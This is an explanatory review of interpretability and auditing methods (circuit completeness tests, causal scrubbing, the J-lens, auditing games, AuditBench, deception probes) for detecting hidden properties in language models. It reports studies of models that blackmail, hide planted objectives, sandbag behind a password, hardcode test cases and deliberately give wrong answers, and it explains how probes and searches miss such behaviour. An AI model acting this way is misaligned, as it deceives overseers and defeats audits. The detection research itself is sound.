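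The experiments show that several different lists of features can describe the same activations, and that size affects which list a researcher gets. An inspector who finds no deception feature in one list may find one, or only its components, in another. Lin and Liu go too far when they conclude that if there is no single correct list, the decomposition is arbitrary up to a rotation of the directions. Most rotations would make many more features active at once, which the sparsity penalty rules out.

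Lin and Liu also examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. They chose the papers deliberately, so the result doesn't show how common the omission is. One assumption they identify for sparse autoencoders is "feature completeness", meaning that the autoencoder captures every feature that affects the model's behaviour. A coverage score is evidence about the reconstruction, so using it to support a claim about the model requires assuming that the reconstruction leaves out nothing important.

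### Error terms in circuit tracing

Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work includes the unexplained part of a model's computation in the explanation itself. It uses transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input using a sparse list of features. In an example from Sawant and Krejčí, a sentence about Michael Jordan may activate one feature for his name and another for sport, which together may activate a feature for discussion of basketball. The researchers replace the MLP layers with transcoders and graph how the features influence each other and the model's answer to one prompt.

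The transcoders don't reproduce the MLP layers exactly. For each layer and token, the researchers subtract the transcoder's output from the real output and add the difference back as an error node. The replacement then gives the same answer as the original model on that prompt. An error node can influence later features, but the graph doesn't show what produced it.

To calculate the completeness score, the researchers first take the connections entering each node, ignore their signs, and scale them to add up to 1. They then work backwards from the answer to find how much each node influences it, counting indirect routes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or the words of the prompt, with more influential nodes counting for more:

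completeness = Σ wₜ(1 − eₜ) / Σ wₜ

Here wₜ is the influence of node t on the answer, and eₜ is the share of its input that comes from error nodes. An invented graph with two features shows the calculation:

| Node | Influence on the answer | Share of input from error nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1.0 | 10% |
| Feature A | 0.6 | 50% |
| Feature B | 0.3 | 20% |

The score is (1.0 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8) / 1.9, or about 76%. Anthropic's researchers also reported a stricter measure, the replacement score, which counts only the influence on the answer that can be traced back to the prompt without meeting an error node. Here it is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 54%. The gap between the two scores tends to grow with the number of steps, because each step can introduce another error.

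Each score applies to a single prompt. The scores also leave out how the model computes which earlier words to attend to, because the method copies the attention patterns from the original run and holds them fixed. A graph could score 100% and still omit the computation that made the model attend to one word instead of another. Engels and colleagues remarked in 2024 that large noise terms complicated the interpretation of circuits. Error nodes improve on this by making the noise measurable and showing where it enters, but the inspector still can't interpret it.

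### Verbalizable representations

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for the part of a model's activations that the model can put into words, rather than trying to account for as much of the activations as possible. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts from the question of how a small change to the activations at one layer would change the final layer. A table of numbers called a Jacobian gives the answer for one prompt. The researchers averaged these tables over a thousand prompts and over many positions in the text, including effects on later tokens:

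J = average of (change in final activations / change in activations at this layer)

Combining J with the model's conversion from final activations to token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. If an activation points strongly along the direction for "lemon", the model is, on average, more likely to output "lemon", now or later. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built from a small number of these directions. The researchers usually allowed up to 25 at a time because about that many were meaningfully active.

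The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but it strongly affected what the model could report. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each item into a part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of the variance, and a part outside it. When they replaced the J-space part with another item's, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the other part at the same overall strength.

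A reconstruction could omit the entire J-space and still explain 90% of the variance, which is another problem with using variance explained to measure coverage.

The J-lens can also reveal contents that affect a model's behaviour in ways that matter for safety. In a test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space. Without any intervention, the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the model said the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

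According to Anthropic's summary, most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and extract answers from a passage, but its performance on questions needing several silent steps of reasoning fell to near zero under the strongest suppression. The lens also gives largely unreadable results in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether they contain something the lens fails to read.

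Even in the layers where it works, the lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", an attempt to hide instructions in text that a model reads, appears as two separate words. More diffuse concepts may not appear at all. The lens also does not show how concepts fit together, so an inspector who sees "user", "trick" and "prevent" could not tell whether the model meant to trick the user or to prevent someone else from doing so.

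The hardest gap to close is that a model can use information that never enters the J-space. In one test, the model correctly continued a passage written in the past tense, but the word "past" never appeared in the lens. When the researchers instead asked when the events took place, "past" did appear as the model read the same passage. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that automatic computations bypass the J-space, but they can't predict which computations will.

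They therefore do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough, since a misaligned behaviour might become automatic too if training reinforces it often enough. The model that learned to describe some loan applicants more harshly may have done so automatically. If so, an inspector could have read its J-space throughout and found no plan to discriminate.

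## Checking the explanation of one behaviour for missing parts

Coverage scores describe how much of a layer's activity a list of features accounts for. An inspector can instead start from a single behaviour, propose a circuit for it, and check whether the circuit leaves out anything that contributes. The best-studied example is the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small that supplies the missing name in the sentence about Mary and John. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found this circuit and proposed three tests for it:

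- Faithfulness: the circuit performs the task about as well as the whole model.
- Completeness: the circuit contains every part that the model uses for the task.
- Minimality: the circuit contains no part that is irrelevant to the task.

### Two paths where one is enough

All three tests involve knocking parts out, which means replacing their output with a fixed value so that they no longer carry information about the prompt. Let M be the whole model and C a proposed circuit. F(C) is the average score on the task when everything outside C is knocked out. A circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. Completeness is more demanding:

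for every subset K of C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small.

Here C∖K is the circuit without the parts in K, and M∖K is the model without them. Removing the same parts should do the same damage to the circuit as to the full model. Wang and colleagues call the difference in performance between C∖K and M∖K the incompleteness score. When K is empty, this comparison is the faithfulness test.

Suppose a model has two separate paths, A and B, and gives the right answer if either works. It scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

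| Proposed circuit | Knocked out | Circuit's score | Model's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit with only path A scores 100% on faithfulness but fails completeness. If A and B were two ways of misleading users, an inspector could find A, confirm that it reproduces the behaviour, disable it, and still have a model that misleads users through B.

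Redundancy also complicates minimality. Knocking out either A or B alone changes nothing, so testing one part at a time would make both look unnecessary. Wang and colleagues therefore keep a part if removing it makes a difference once some other set of parts is gone. With B already knocked out, removing A lowers the score from 1 to 0, so A belongs in the circuit. They would exclude a part that made no difference whatever else was removed.

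In this model, an automated search that deletes parts one at a time would remove the first path it reached and then have to keep the other. It would return half of the mechanism with a perfect faithfulness score.

### What the tests found in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The whole model averaged 3.56. To knock out a head, they replaced its output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name appears twice but keeps the grammar. The 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of the whole model, achieving 87% of its performance.

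Three of those heads, the name movers, copy the remaining name into the answer. The researchers knocked out all three to check for duplicates, and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had compensated by copying the name instead. The researchers added the eight with the largest effect to their circuit and called them backup name movers. Before the knockout, four of the eight had already behaved much like name movers, while the rest had behaved in various other ways. The researchers suspected that the backups resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks with backup components, but they did not establish this.

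A faithfulness test would not have revealed the backups. The researchers tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads that left them out, and its logit difference came within 0.1 of the whole model's, closer than that of the full 26-head circuit. The simpler circuit also left out two "negative" heads, which lower the score of the right name. Knocking those two out of the 26-head circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07, or 114% of the whole model's. The simpler circuit's omissions may therefore have partly offset one another, since a circuit can match the model closely because it omits some parts that help and some that hinder.

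The completeness tests only partly separated the two circuits. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues looked for revealing ones in three ways. When they knocked out random subsets or whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, the 26-head circuit looked complete and the simpler one clearly did not. They then built up subsets one head at a time to make the incompleteness score as large as possible, and found some on which the 26-head circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The simpler circuit did about equally badly on this test. The subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not work out what the 26-head circuit was missing.

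Judged by the random subsets alone, the explanation would have seemed to miss nothing important. A good completeness score is therefore weak evidence unless the researchers also report how hard they searched for a bad score.

These tests also covered only attention heads, because the researchers left the MLP layers running throughout. No single MLP layer after the first seemed to matter much, but when they knocked out all the layers after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model now preferred the wrong name. So the circuit is at best a complete list of the attention heads involved.

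The explanation also does not extend far beyond the 15 sentence templates the researchers used. When they inserted a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, so that both names appeared twice, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Some of the circuit's heads attended to the extra "Mary", which the original explanation had not covered.

### Causal scrubbing

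A list of parts can be right while the account of what they do is wrong. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests both together. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes it as intervening on every connection in the network:

1. The researcher draws a simple diagram of the supposed computation and states which parts of the model carry which quantity in the diagram.
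2. For each connection outside the supposed circuit, the procedure substitutes the activation from a randomly chosen prompt.
3. For each connection inside the circuit, it substitutes the activation from a random prompt on which the supposed quantity has the same value.
4. It repeats this back through the network, and the researcher compares the loss with the original model's.

The result is ΔL = average loss after scrubbing − average loss before. If the diagram is right, the substitutions change only things that don't matter, so ΔL is close to zero.

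An experiment on GPT-2 small shows the idea, although it is only one step of a full scrub. Four heads in the circuit steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Suppose someone claims that these heads pass on only the position of that name. Then replacing their output with their output on a sentence that has different names in the same positions should not change the logit difference. When Wang and colleagues did this, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. The claim was incomplete because the heads also pass on which name it is.

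Causal scrubbing can also reveal a missing path that nobody suspects. Suppose the model with paths A and B should answer "yes" to half of its prompts and "no" to the rest. It answers "yes" if either path outputs "yes". A researcher who knows only about A treats B as irrelevant, so B receives activations from random prompts. B then outputs "yes" on half of the "no" prompts, and the model's accuracy drops from 100% to 75%. But if the researcher tests only "yes" prompts, the random activations also come from "yes" prompts, and the test doesn't reveal B's role.

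How strongly a ΔL close to zero supports a hypothesis depends on how much the hypothesis allows the procedure to replace. If a hypothesis makes every activation depend on the entire prompt, the procedure can only replace each activation with itself, so ΔL is exactly zero even though the hypothesis explains nothing. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) is therefore too generous in treating a ΔL close to zero as strong evidence that the hypothesis captures the necessary mechanisms. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka add that the method can misidentify correlated features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks the method as the most permissive of three related tests.

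Even so, few circuits come close to passing it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that its circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. In early results, one of the method's two conditions was by itself much harder to satisfy than a test that replaced activations with their average. The full procedure also takes a lot of computation, because it treats each path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

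### How the method of ablation changes the score

Knocking a part out is also called ablation, and researchers do it in many ways. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, identify six choices involved. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way.

| Choice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Attention heads, single neurons, sparse features |
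| What to ablate | A part, one connection, a whole path |
| Replacement value | Zero, the average, noise, the value from another prompt |
| Token positions | All of them, or only some |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a run on an altered prompt |
| Which set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

The replacement value matters because later parts may depend on a head's usual output. Suppose a head outputs 4 or 6 depending on the prompt, and the next part subtracts 5. Replacing the head's output with its average, 5, removes only the information about the prompt. Replacing it with zero makes the next part output −5, which never occurs in normal use, and the resulting errors might have little to do with the task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that using averages also leads to much more complete circuits than using values from another prompt.

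Ablating whole heads is a weaker test than ablating connections. The GPT-2 small circuit specifies which heads pass information to which, but Wang and colleagues tested it by ablating the heads outside it. This left every connection among the remaining heads working, including connections that are not part of the circuit.

Miller and colleagues tested this circuit and two others and found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to such choices. They conclude that the scores reflect the researchers' methods as well as the circuits. The 87% for GPT-2 small therefore applies only to one circuit under one kind of ablation, and another kind could give the same circuit a higher or lower score. In 2026, Barez and colleagues were still proposing a common framework for evaluating such claims.

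A finding that a part does nothing needs the same care. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) argues that neither a drop in performance nor the lack of one is enough to interpret the ablation of a single head. Researchers also have to check exactly what the intervention sets to zero, use a measure that can still register a change, and compare the head with matched controls on data not used to select it. If a model already performs as badly as the measure can record, removing an important head will appear to change nothing.

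### Several explanations that pass the same tests

More than one circuit may pass every test perfectly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compares definitions of minimality using a six-part network that also illustrates this problem. The network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its output is 1 when an odd number of its parts output 1, an operation called XOR.

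| Part | What it outputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | x₂ |
| 2 and 3 | x₁ |
| 4 and 5 | 1 if the inputs differ, otherwise 0 |
| 6 | Always 0 |

Parts 2 and 3 cancel each other, as do parts 4 and 5, so the network always outputs x₂. Part 1 alone produces the same output. So do parts 2 and 4 together, because combining x₁ with whether the inputs differ also gives x₂.

These two circuits share no parts, yet both pass all three tests that Wang and colleagues proposed, if a knocked-out part outputs 0. For example, knocking part 1 out of its circuit makes the circuit output 0. Knocking it out of the whole network also gives 0, because the remaining parts cancel out. For the other circuit, knocking out either or both of its two parts also leaves the circuit and the network with the same output.

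An inspector who found part 1 would have a faithful, complete and minimal explanation in which nothing compares the two inputs. But the network compares them in two places, and a second output could use the result. A complete explanation of one behaviour does not show that the rest of the model does nothing, so it can't establish that something is absent from the whole model.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations in trained networks small enough to search thoroughly. In one network, which computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found 85 circuits that perfectly reproduced its behaviour. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

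They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they set a step in the algorithm to the value it would have on another input, gave the matching neurons their activations from that input, and compared the algorithm's output with the network's. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

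Such differences matter when we want to know whether a model computes a particular thing. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse". Only the first version includes a step that detects two 1s. If both descriptions fit the network equally well, these tests can't show whether it contains a detector for two 1s.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

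These are toy networks, and some of the results suggest that real models might have fewer competing explanations. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, and a language model performs many tasks. The 85 circuits had also passed only a faithfulness test, so a completeness test might rule some out. But it could not choose between hundreds of interpretations of the same circuit, because it checks only which parts belong. Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations may be acceptable if all of them predict or control the behaviour well. That works for someone who wants to change a behaviour, but an inspector who has to say whether a mechanism exists needs the explanations to agree about it.

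Lin and Liu conclude that passing such tests identifies a mechanism only if researchers also state the assumptions that connect the tests to the mechanism. One assumption is that an intervention does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, but interventions clearly do activate the backup name movers. Lin and Liu criticise Wang and colleagues for not stating another assumption, that the circuit includes every relevant pathway. This criticism is a little unfair, because Wang and colleagues tested for missing parts and reported that their circuit failed the hardest version of the test.

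### Circuits with provable guarantees

Two methods from 2026 replace some of this sampling with guarantees, and they guarantee different things. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the choice of example prompts or images, since changing a few can change which circuit a search finds. Their method deletes each example with probability p, runs the search on what is left, and repeats this many times. It includes a part that appears in more than a share τ of the runs, excludes one that is absent from more than that share, and makes no decision about the rest. With high statistical confidence, the decisions it does make stay the same if someone adds, removes or swaps up to r examples, where

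r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

For instance, τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9 give r = 5. Anani and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers and to GPT-2 small, including the task with Mary and John. On language tasks, their circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than those from the ordinary search and were at least as accurate.

But a search can make the same mistake every time. In the model with two paths, a search that always deleted A first would return B on every run, and the method would certify that A is not part of the circuit. The certified circuit also leaves out the undecided parts, some of which may contribute.

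Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit is faithful for every image within a distance ε of some chosen images. This means that the outputs of the circuit and the full network never differ by more than a tolerance δ on any image in that region. To prove this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A program called a verifier then calculates limits on how far the two outputs can differ. They delete parts one at a time, keeping a deletion only if the proof still succeeds.

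The baseline was an ordinary search that checked only sampled images. The parts are neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and image filters for the other three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Average parts, sampled | Average parts, proven | Average time, proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 47% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
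| GTSRB | 28% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 10% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled search took less than a second each time, but most of its circuits gave outputs that differed from the network's by more than the tolerance on at least one input close to the chosen images. The proven circuits were slightly larger on average, which suggests that sampling had left out parts the network needs for some nearby inputs.

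In this experiment, the parts outside the circuit stayed at zero. Hadad and colleagues can also prove that a circuit stays faithful on the chosen images when the outside parts take any values that inputs in the region could produce. This check could expose a redundant path. If the right answer is "no" and path B can still take the value it has on a "yes" input, a circuit containing only A will fail the check. But the region has to include an input that makes B output "yes", and a region of slight variations on a few images may not.

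The same work also shows how to prove that no faithful circuit is smaller than a given size. If disturbing a set of parts breaks the network's behaviour, every faithful circuit must include at least one part from that set. Three such sets with no parts in common would prove that every faithful circuit has at least three parts. The argument requires that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, which Hadad and colleagues prove under certain conditions on the region and on the values that parts outside the circuit can take.

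All their proofs concern small image classifiers. They acknowledge that verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models, and their guarantees do not cover images outside the chosen regions.

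## Testing a search with properties planted on purpose

When researchers can't prove that a search is complete, they can still measure how often it misses something by running it on models with known, planted properties. In an auditing game, one team trains properties into a model, and a second team searches for them without knowing what they are. The teams can then check which properties the search missed. Researchers call a model trained for this purpose a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

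### Two games with human teams

Later tests followed the pattern of *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025). The researchers trained a model to have the hidden aim of pleasing the reward model, the automated scorer whose ratings guide training, and then trained it further to conceal this aim. According to *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), three of the four teams that searched for the aim found it. Their tools included sparse autoencoders, and *The Model Organism Lottery*, by Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), describes teams identifying the aim from the features that were active. The 2025 study also introduced a method that needs no access to activations, in which the searcher has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to conceal something as the assistant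 may still reveal it when writing as the user.

The result shows that people can find a concealed aim and that inspecting features can help. But all four teams searched the same model for the same property, so the result is little evidence of how often such searches fail in general. The teams also couldn't repeat the test with that model once they knew the answer.

A fair game also needs harmless models, because otherwise searchers who report a problem every time would get a perfect score. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the AI Security Institute included them. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, doing worse on tests unless the prompt contained a password. A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password, which proved that it had the ability. The harmless models could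 behave oddly, as long as this didn't affect their test scores.

The searchers had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones as sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, below the average of two and a half expected from random guessing. The probes indicated deception in a sandbagging model across many tasks, but they also responded to harmless behavior, so the searchers had trouble knowing when to trust them.

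The other team was trying to fool the searchers, so these models may have been harder to catch than ones that learn to sandbag by accident. Taylor and colleagues also say that testing ten models, five of them in a practice round, with one team of searchers is not enough to support any statistical guarantee.

### AuditBench

AuditBench is a larger test, with more planted models and searchers who can start afresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours include flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations on AI safety. The researchers made four versions of the model for each behaviour, 56 in all. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models to stop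 confessing. One version of each pair learned only from answers that did not confess, while the other also learned from confessions labelled as bad examples.

The searcher was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In each run, it questioned the target, using at most one extra tool, and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The agent made 16 runs for each combination of target model and tool.

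The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only question the model. The best results came from three tools that work entirely through text. One has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, another has it write the user's messages, and the third supplies the first words of its answer. These tools made no difference when the agent operated them by itself, but success rose to between 51.6% and 58.0% when a second model generated a wide range of prompts for them.

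Five other tools read or altered the target's activations, and their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Success with activation tools, compared with questioning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discreet answers only | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| Conversations | Discreet answers only | About the same |
| Documents | Also confessions as bad examples | 3.5 points lower |
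| Conversations | Also confessions as bad examples | 3.8 points lower |

Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. The agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by questioning the model, and in 8 of 16 when it could see the active features. With other tools, it found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. The researchers had used this model and 11 others while developing their tools, so the result may overstate how well the tools work.

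Some failures came from the agent rather than its tools. One model cheats at impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A more capable agent might have followed up the clue, so the scores could understate what the tools can do. But an inspector who claims that nothing is there has to rely on the whole search, including the agent, and the best version of this search failed in 42% of runs. With that miss rate and the 10% prior used earlier, a clean result would leave a 4.5% risk.

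AuditBench measures misses but provides little information about false alarms, because every target has a hidden behaviour. An agent that must produce ten guesses would also produce ten about a harmless model.

Planting a behaviour doesn't guarantee that it is clearly present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen model did. Only 7 passed. If a search finds nothing in one of the other six, it is hard to tell whether the search or the planting failed.

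### Separating a tool's contribution from good questions

An interpretability tool can seem to reveal something the model would have explained if asked. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the facts. A third learned to explain their real rule, a third to give a false explanation based on other facts, and a third to give no explanation.

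An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with extra information, and predicted the rest. Each figure is the percentage it predicted correctly.

| Extra information | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
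| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the decision, was the only tool in the table that reliably improved the predictions. The logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into token scores, did not improve them. When a model's explanations of itself were truthful, asking for them worked better than any tool.

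Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output gives about the model's decision beyond what the agent could learn from the input, the ten decisions and any explanation. If I is zero, even a perfect agent gains nothing from the tool.

The researchers then looked at what the tools' scores measured in the car-buying models. The identity of the fact being scored explained 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, and whether the rule used that fact explained only another 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens mostly detected that a fact was present, while relevance patching detected whether the rule used it. An inspector looking for deception faces the same difficulty, since a model can represent deception without using that representation.

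### What a perfect score would show

Suppose that a search did find every planted property. The number of planted cases limits what one can conclude. If the search misses a share m of such cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of it finding all n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

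For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Planted cases, all found | Upper bound on the miss rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 14 | 19% | 21% |
| 56 | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If the true miss rate were above the bound, the search would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. A single miss raises the bound considerably. Finding 13 of 14 planted properties gives a bound of 30%, and finding 299 of 300 gives a bound of 1.6%.

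Such numbers are easy to overstate because the cases are rarely independent. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, each in four versions. If a future search found all 56 models, the bound would be 5.2% if they were independent cases. But if a search that finds a behaviour in one version nearly always finds it in the other three, the result counts as about 14 cases, and the bound is 19%. Running the search 16 times on each model makes that model's estimate more precise but adds no new cases. Models used to tune the search shouldn't be counted.

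The study that screened the Qwen models reports that its own search method worked on all seven that passed. Seven successes out of seven is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 35%. The result also doesn't cover models whose behaviour is too faint to pass the screening, which are probably harder to catch.

Planting more cases tightens the bound on the miss rate only for properties like the planted ones, because the calculation treats the property the inspector is worried about as a random draw from the same collection. Testing a search on three hundred models trained to flatter their users could establish that it misses at most 1% of planted flattery, but its miss rate for deceptive alignment could still be anything up to 100%.

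### Planting deception without knowing what counts

Someone can check for flattery or invented citations by reading a model's output. Strategic deception is harder to plant because it depends on the model's beliefs and goals. Smith and colleagues doubt the existing test examples because of several cases.

One example comes from MASK, a set of prompts designed to test honesty. The model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House, who has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist might, and seems to have treated the scene as fiction. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, and most rated them much less plausible than prompts from real applications.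 When asked who would write such a prompt, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher.

In another test, the user said that a correct answer would help with a harmful project and asked for a single-letter answer. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter. It then explained that it was trying to disrupt the project, which a model trying to mislead the user would be unlikely to reveal.

In a third test, the researchers told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, and then had great difficulty getting the model to say otherwise. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, Gemini nearly always identified itself as Gemini when told it could stop role-playing. The researchers concluded that the Qwen instruction had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was not a lie.

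Mislabelled examples weaken the statistical bound. Suppose a detector catches all 300 cases in a test set, but only 30 involve strategic deception. The upper bound on its miss rate for strategic deception is then 9.5% instead of 1%. If none of the cases involve strategic deception, the test provides no bound for it.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways round the problem. Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive for making them. Such statements are easier to produce in quantity, but labelling them still requires knowing what the model believes. Researchers could also use cases in which a model writes out a plan to deceive before it answers. These cases are usually clear, but a detector tested only on them may have learned just to recognise talk about deception. Using the written reasoning as the label would also mark deception without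 a written plan as honest. Fine-tuning a model to deceive raises the same questions about motive, because a model trained to misbehave when it sees a certain phrase may be acting on a plan or may only have learned a reflex.

### Probes on unfamiliar inputs

Even with accurate labels, a detector may work only on inputs like those in its training set. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested this on Google's Gemma 3 models by instructing them to answer factual questions truthfully half the time and falsely the other half, then training probes to tell the two kinds of answer apart. Kumar scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random deceptive answer a higher score than a random honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

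On ordinary answers, the probes scored at least 0.998. Kumar then told the models to answer in other styles, such as those of a pirate, a poet or a child. On the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the average score over eight styles fell to 0.485, so an instruction about tone was enough to make the probe useless, without any attempt at evasion.

Kumar then added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probe on the other four. It scored 0.983, which he takes as evidence that the weakness comes from narrow training data. But the new probe read layer 34, while the old one had read layer 27. At layer 34, a probe trained without the extra styles already scored 0.921 on the same four. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the change of layer, with the more varied training data adding only about 0.06. An inspector can't be sure of having picked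 a good layer unless someone has tested the probe on the kind of input that matters.

The probes also transferred badly between kinds of deception. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe trained on the factual questions scored 0.147 on examples where the model contradicted its own beliefs. This score is far below chance, so the probe usually gave the honest answer a higher deception score than the deceptive one.

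These probes probably did not detect lying. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model may have answered correctly despite its instructions. On the two models where Kumar checked, the probe separated these answers from honest ones as well as it did real lies, so it had probably learned to recognise an instruction to lie, as he suggests. He worked alone and with a single family of models, so others need to repeat the results. Even so, a probe can clearly score almost perfectly on familiar examples and still fail when people start using the model differently.

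### Making planted properties more like natural ones

Accidental unwanted properties arise during ordinary training, alongside everything else the model learns. Researchers usually plant test properties afterwards with brief, specialised training, which can leave traces that make those properties unusually easy to find.

Szablewski and colleagues measured how much the planting method matters. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing the military. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so the resulting models showed it about equally often. In the most realistic version, they reran a stage of the model's original training with the quirk worked into the data. They also made copies by training a different base model on a planted model's answers.

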